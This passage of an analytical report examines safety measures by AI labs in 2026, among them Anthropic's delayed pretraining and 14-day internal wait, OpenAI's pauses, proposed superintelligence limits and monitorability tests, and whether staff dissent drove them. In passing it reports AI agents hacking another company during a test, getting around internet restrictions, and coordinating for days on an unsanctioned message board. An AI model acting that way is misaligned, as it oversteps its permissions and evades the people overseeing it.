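Alongside Anthropic's proposals for a law, Amodei announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if it wasn't satisfied by January (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Smaller research projects continued.

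Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that more than 100 additional Anthropic employees, including senior technical leaders, are moving to safety and security work. They make up about 2 percent of the company and join dozens who had already moved. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems. Before adopting a major new training method, it now assesses whether the method would make models harder to monitor. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed had asked companies to go further and not adopt methods that reduce monitorability at all.

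On December 2, Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reported that Anthropic had also postponed the general release of some advanced models that did not meet its standards, and had limited internal use of one model while testing continued. Limiting internal use matters more to the staff debate, because withholding a model from release does not remove the dangers inside the lab.

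Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research into more capable successors. Safety and security research is exempt. Anthropic's launches of September 22 and November 9 were about seven weeks apart. If new frontier models arrived that often, the 14-day wait would keep capability researchers on an older model for two weeks in every seven. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days, which is longer than seven weeks, so at that pace capability researchers would never get to use the newest model. But his proposal covers only significantly more capable models, so not every launch would trigger the wait.

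The delay to the pretraining run is small relative to the speedup METR estimated at Anthropic. METR spent part of the autumn inside the company and estimated that it was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If a six-week delay stopped all progress, a company moving at double speed would still achieve in the other 46 weeks of the year what used to take 92. At 1.3 times the earlier speed, the low end of METR's range, it would achieve what used to take about 60 weeks.

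Tech Trenches also asks how outsiders could know the delay happened, since only Anthropic knew the original date and only Anthropic decides when it is ready to start. That is a fair criticism of the announcement, but embedded evaluators could check the schedule, and a company that invented a delay in a share-sale filing would risk legal trouble. The 14-day wait is harder to verify, because someone would have to review each job that used the new model and decide whether it was safety work.

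Hours later Altman and Brockman published their essay on limits to superintelligence. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build it than build it in a way that surrendered human control, and that every frontier lab should make the same commitment. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, and the test for the first threshold should focus on monitorability, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). They disclosed no new delay but pointed to the September pause, which they said had come at a "real competitive cost", and complained that OpenAI has to make such decisions without knowing what its rivals are doing.

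They want shared standards so that progress can continue "without putting those who exercise greater caution at a competitive disadvantage", as quoted in Mint's *People must remain in control of future*. Their essay doesn't specify a first limit, who would verify it or what the penalty for crossing it would be. OpenAI would leave the limits to an agreement among labs, whereas Amodei wants public agencies or licensed testers to have the legal power to block training and deployment. Business Standard points out that even Anthropic's waiting period is an experiment at one company, and that there is no accepted method for deciding whether a model is safe to help train its successor.

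### Meta and the White House

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a joint slowdown. In mid-September he implied that the industry didn't need one and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. He seemed to be arguing that each company can hold back when it sees a reason to. Meta's conduct gives this some support, as it had disclosed in August that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test. But a company relying on its own judgement will hold back only after it notices a problem, and OpenAI's agents worked together for days on an unsanctioned message board.

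Donald Trump, who had rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, vowed on September 29 never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The same day, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. The companies agreed to oversight that they would largely run themselves, and Trump called the accord "morally binding" instead of legally enforceable. His administration accepts some restrictions, since in the summer it limited who could use several new models. Amodei also praised it for setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a law imposing a waiting period would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto, so Democratic control of Congress won't be enough.

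### How far the steps met staff demands

| 2026 | Step | Effect | Compared with what staff asked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February** | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause | Removes a commitment | The opposite of a pause |
| **August** | OpenAI pauses some training for two weeks and holds its largest run until August 28 | Delays training | A brief, partial pause |
| **August** | Anthropic pauses riskier training environments | Delays part of training | Addresses a cause of the danger without stopping development |
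| **September** | OpenAI pauses work on its most capable models | Stops training until a condition is met | A pause at one company, of unknown length |
| **September** | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Withholds release | Meets the demand to withhold an unsafe model |
| **November 22** | Pachocki proposes common limits | Proposes a rule | Pacing, if rivals agree |
| **November 30** | Anthropic postpones pretraining | Delays training by at least six weeks | A short delay, without a halt |
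| **November 30** | Anthropic tries a 14-day wait | Restricts internal use | Slows self-improvement slightly |
| **November 30** | Altman and Brockman call for limits | Proposes a rule | Pacing, with no date or number |

None of these steps satisfies the insiders who told Mills that companies should stop training new models entirely. The companies have not adopted a temporary ban on improving capabilities, which Jacob Coxon gave as an example, or met David Robinson's condition that new science come before significantly more capable systems. Altman came close to Robinson's position when he told the UN Security Council in September that developers should not train a system unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control (The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*). The same article cites a Washington Post report that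 OpenAI and Anthropic had kept releasing advanced models after calling for a slower pace.

These steps support Geoffrey Irving's argument that a company can slow down alone. OpenAI twice stopped some training without waiting for a rival and remained a leading lab. Anthropic's decision is more surprising. Mowshowitz had concluded from the company's October filing that it was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that its business plan relied on AI that speeds up AI research. The six weeks and the 14-day experiment don't refute his conclusions, but they are more than he expected Anthropic to do without its competitors.

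### What caused the steps

OpenAI acted mostly in response to accidents. The company says that it paused training after the Hugging Face break-in and again after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Each pause responded directly to the weakness that the accident had exposed. If the New York Times report that House Democrats cited is right, two employees had warned about poor monitoring earlier, but their warnings changed little until agents had broken into another company.

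According to Amodei, no accident prompted Anthropic's delay. The Axios report of November 24 can't have caused it either. In a filing it made public on October 26, Anthropic had already told investors that it was delaying pretraining of a new frontier model by more than a month. This was almost certainly the same delay, since its spokesperson cited a pretraining delay in reply to Axios. In the filing, Anthropic said it wanted to protect the model's weights and the company's intellectual property from theft. In November, it cited alignment as well as security. Both reasons can be sincere, but protecting trade secrets serves shareholders as well as the public, so a company could decide on this delay without sharing its staff's fears about control.

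Politics probably influenced the proposals more than the pauses. The Business Times reports that the Democrats' midterm victories and growing public concern had made safety legislation more likely, and a company that expects a law has good reason to publish its own outline first. The elections came after every OpenAI pause and after Anthropic's filing. But some lawmakers were already working on an "AI Kill Switch" bill in August, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The threat of regulation could therefore have contributed to the earlier steps too.

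Tech Trenches gives a reason to doubt how much regulation Anthropic wants. In October Politico reported on a draft bill the company had been promoting in Congress. The draft would have let the government ask a judge to halt a model only if there was an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Six weeks later Amodei publicly called for much broader powers. He may have changed his mind, or the company may ask for less when it thinks a bill could pass.

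The commercial evidence is mixed. Anthropic warned investors that pauses could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors, yet its shares closed 15.9 percent higher on the day Amodei announced the delay. The rise suggests that investors didn't see six weeks as a serious loss. It doesn't show that they rewarded caution, because the stock had fallen the week before and an index provider was adding it that day, which forces some funds to buy. Looking responsible may also help a company recruit, since Coxon moved to Anthropic partly for its reputation on safety.

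Timing makes staff pressure look more influential than it may have been. Between July 28 and November 30 there were at least five prominent acts of dissent: the open letter, Coxon's thread, Robinson's essay, the letter from the dismissed researchers and the Axios report. Of the 126 days in that period, 75 fell within three weeks of one of these acts, counting the day of the act itself, so a company announcement on a random day would have had about a 60 percent chance of appearing to follow staff pressure.

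The evidence is better for GPT-6.1 Astra, because KTVU connects the decision to concerns that OpenAI's researchers had voiced. But reporting that a model failed its tests is part of a researcher's job. It would count as dissent if staff had talked executives out of releasing the model, but OpenAI has not said that this happened.

Pachocki is another link, because he signed the July letter and four months later wrote the proposal that Altman promoted. His subordinates may have influenced him. Mikita Balesni had posted a proposal to preserve monitorability in a Slack channel that included Pachocki, and OpenAI now wants monitorability to be the test for its first threshold. OpenAI took this position publicly about two months after firing Balesni. But Pachocki had been worrying about the same technical problem himself, and no public document shows that he took the idea from his staff.

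Anthropic's delay is the most likely to have been caused by staff, because no accident forced it. The company disclosed it seven weeks after Coxon's resignation, by which time some of its senior researchers had publicly agreed with much of what he said. Dated records of the decision and of who argued for it would show whether those objections influenced the company or whether the fear of theft was enough to cause the delay.
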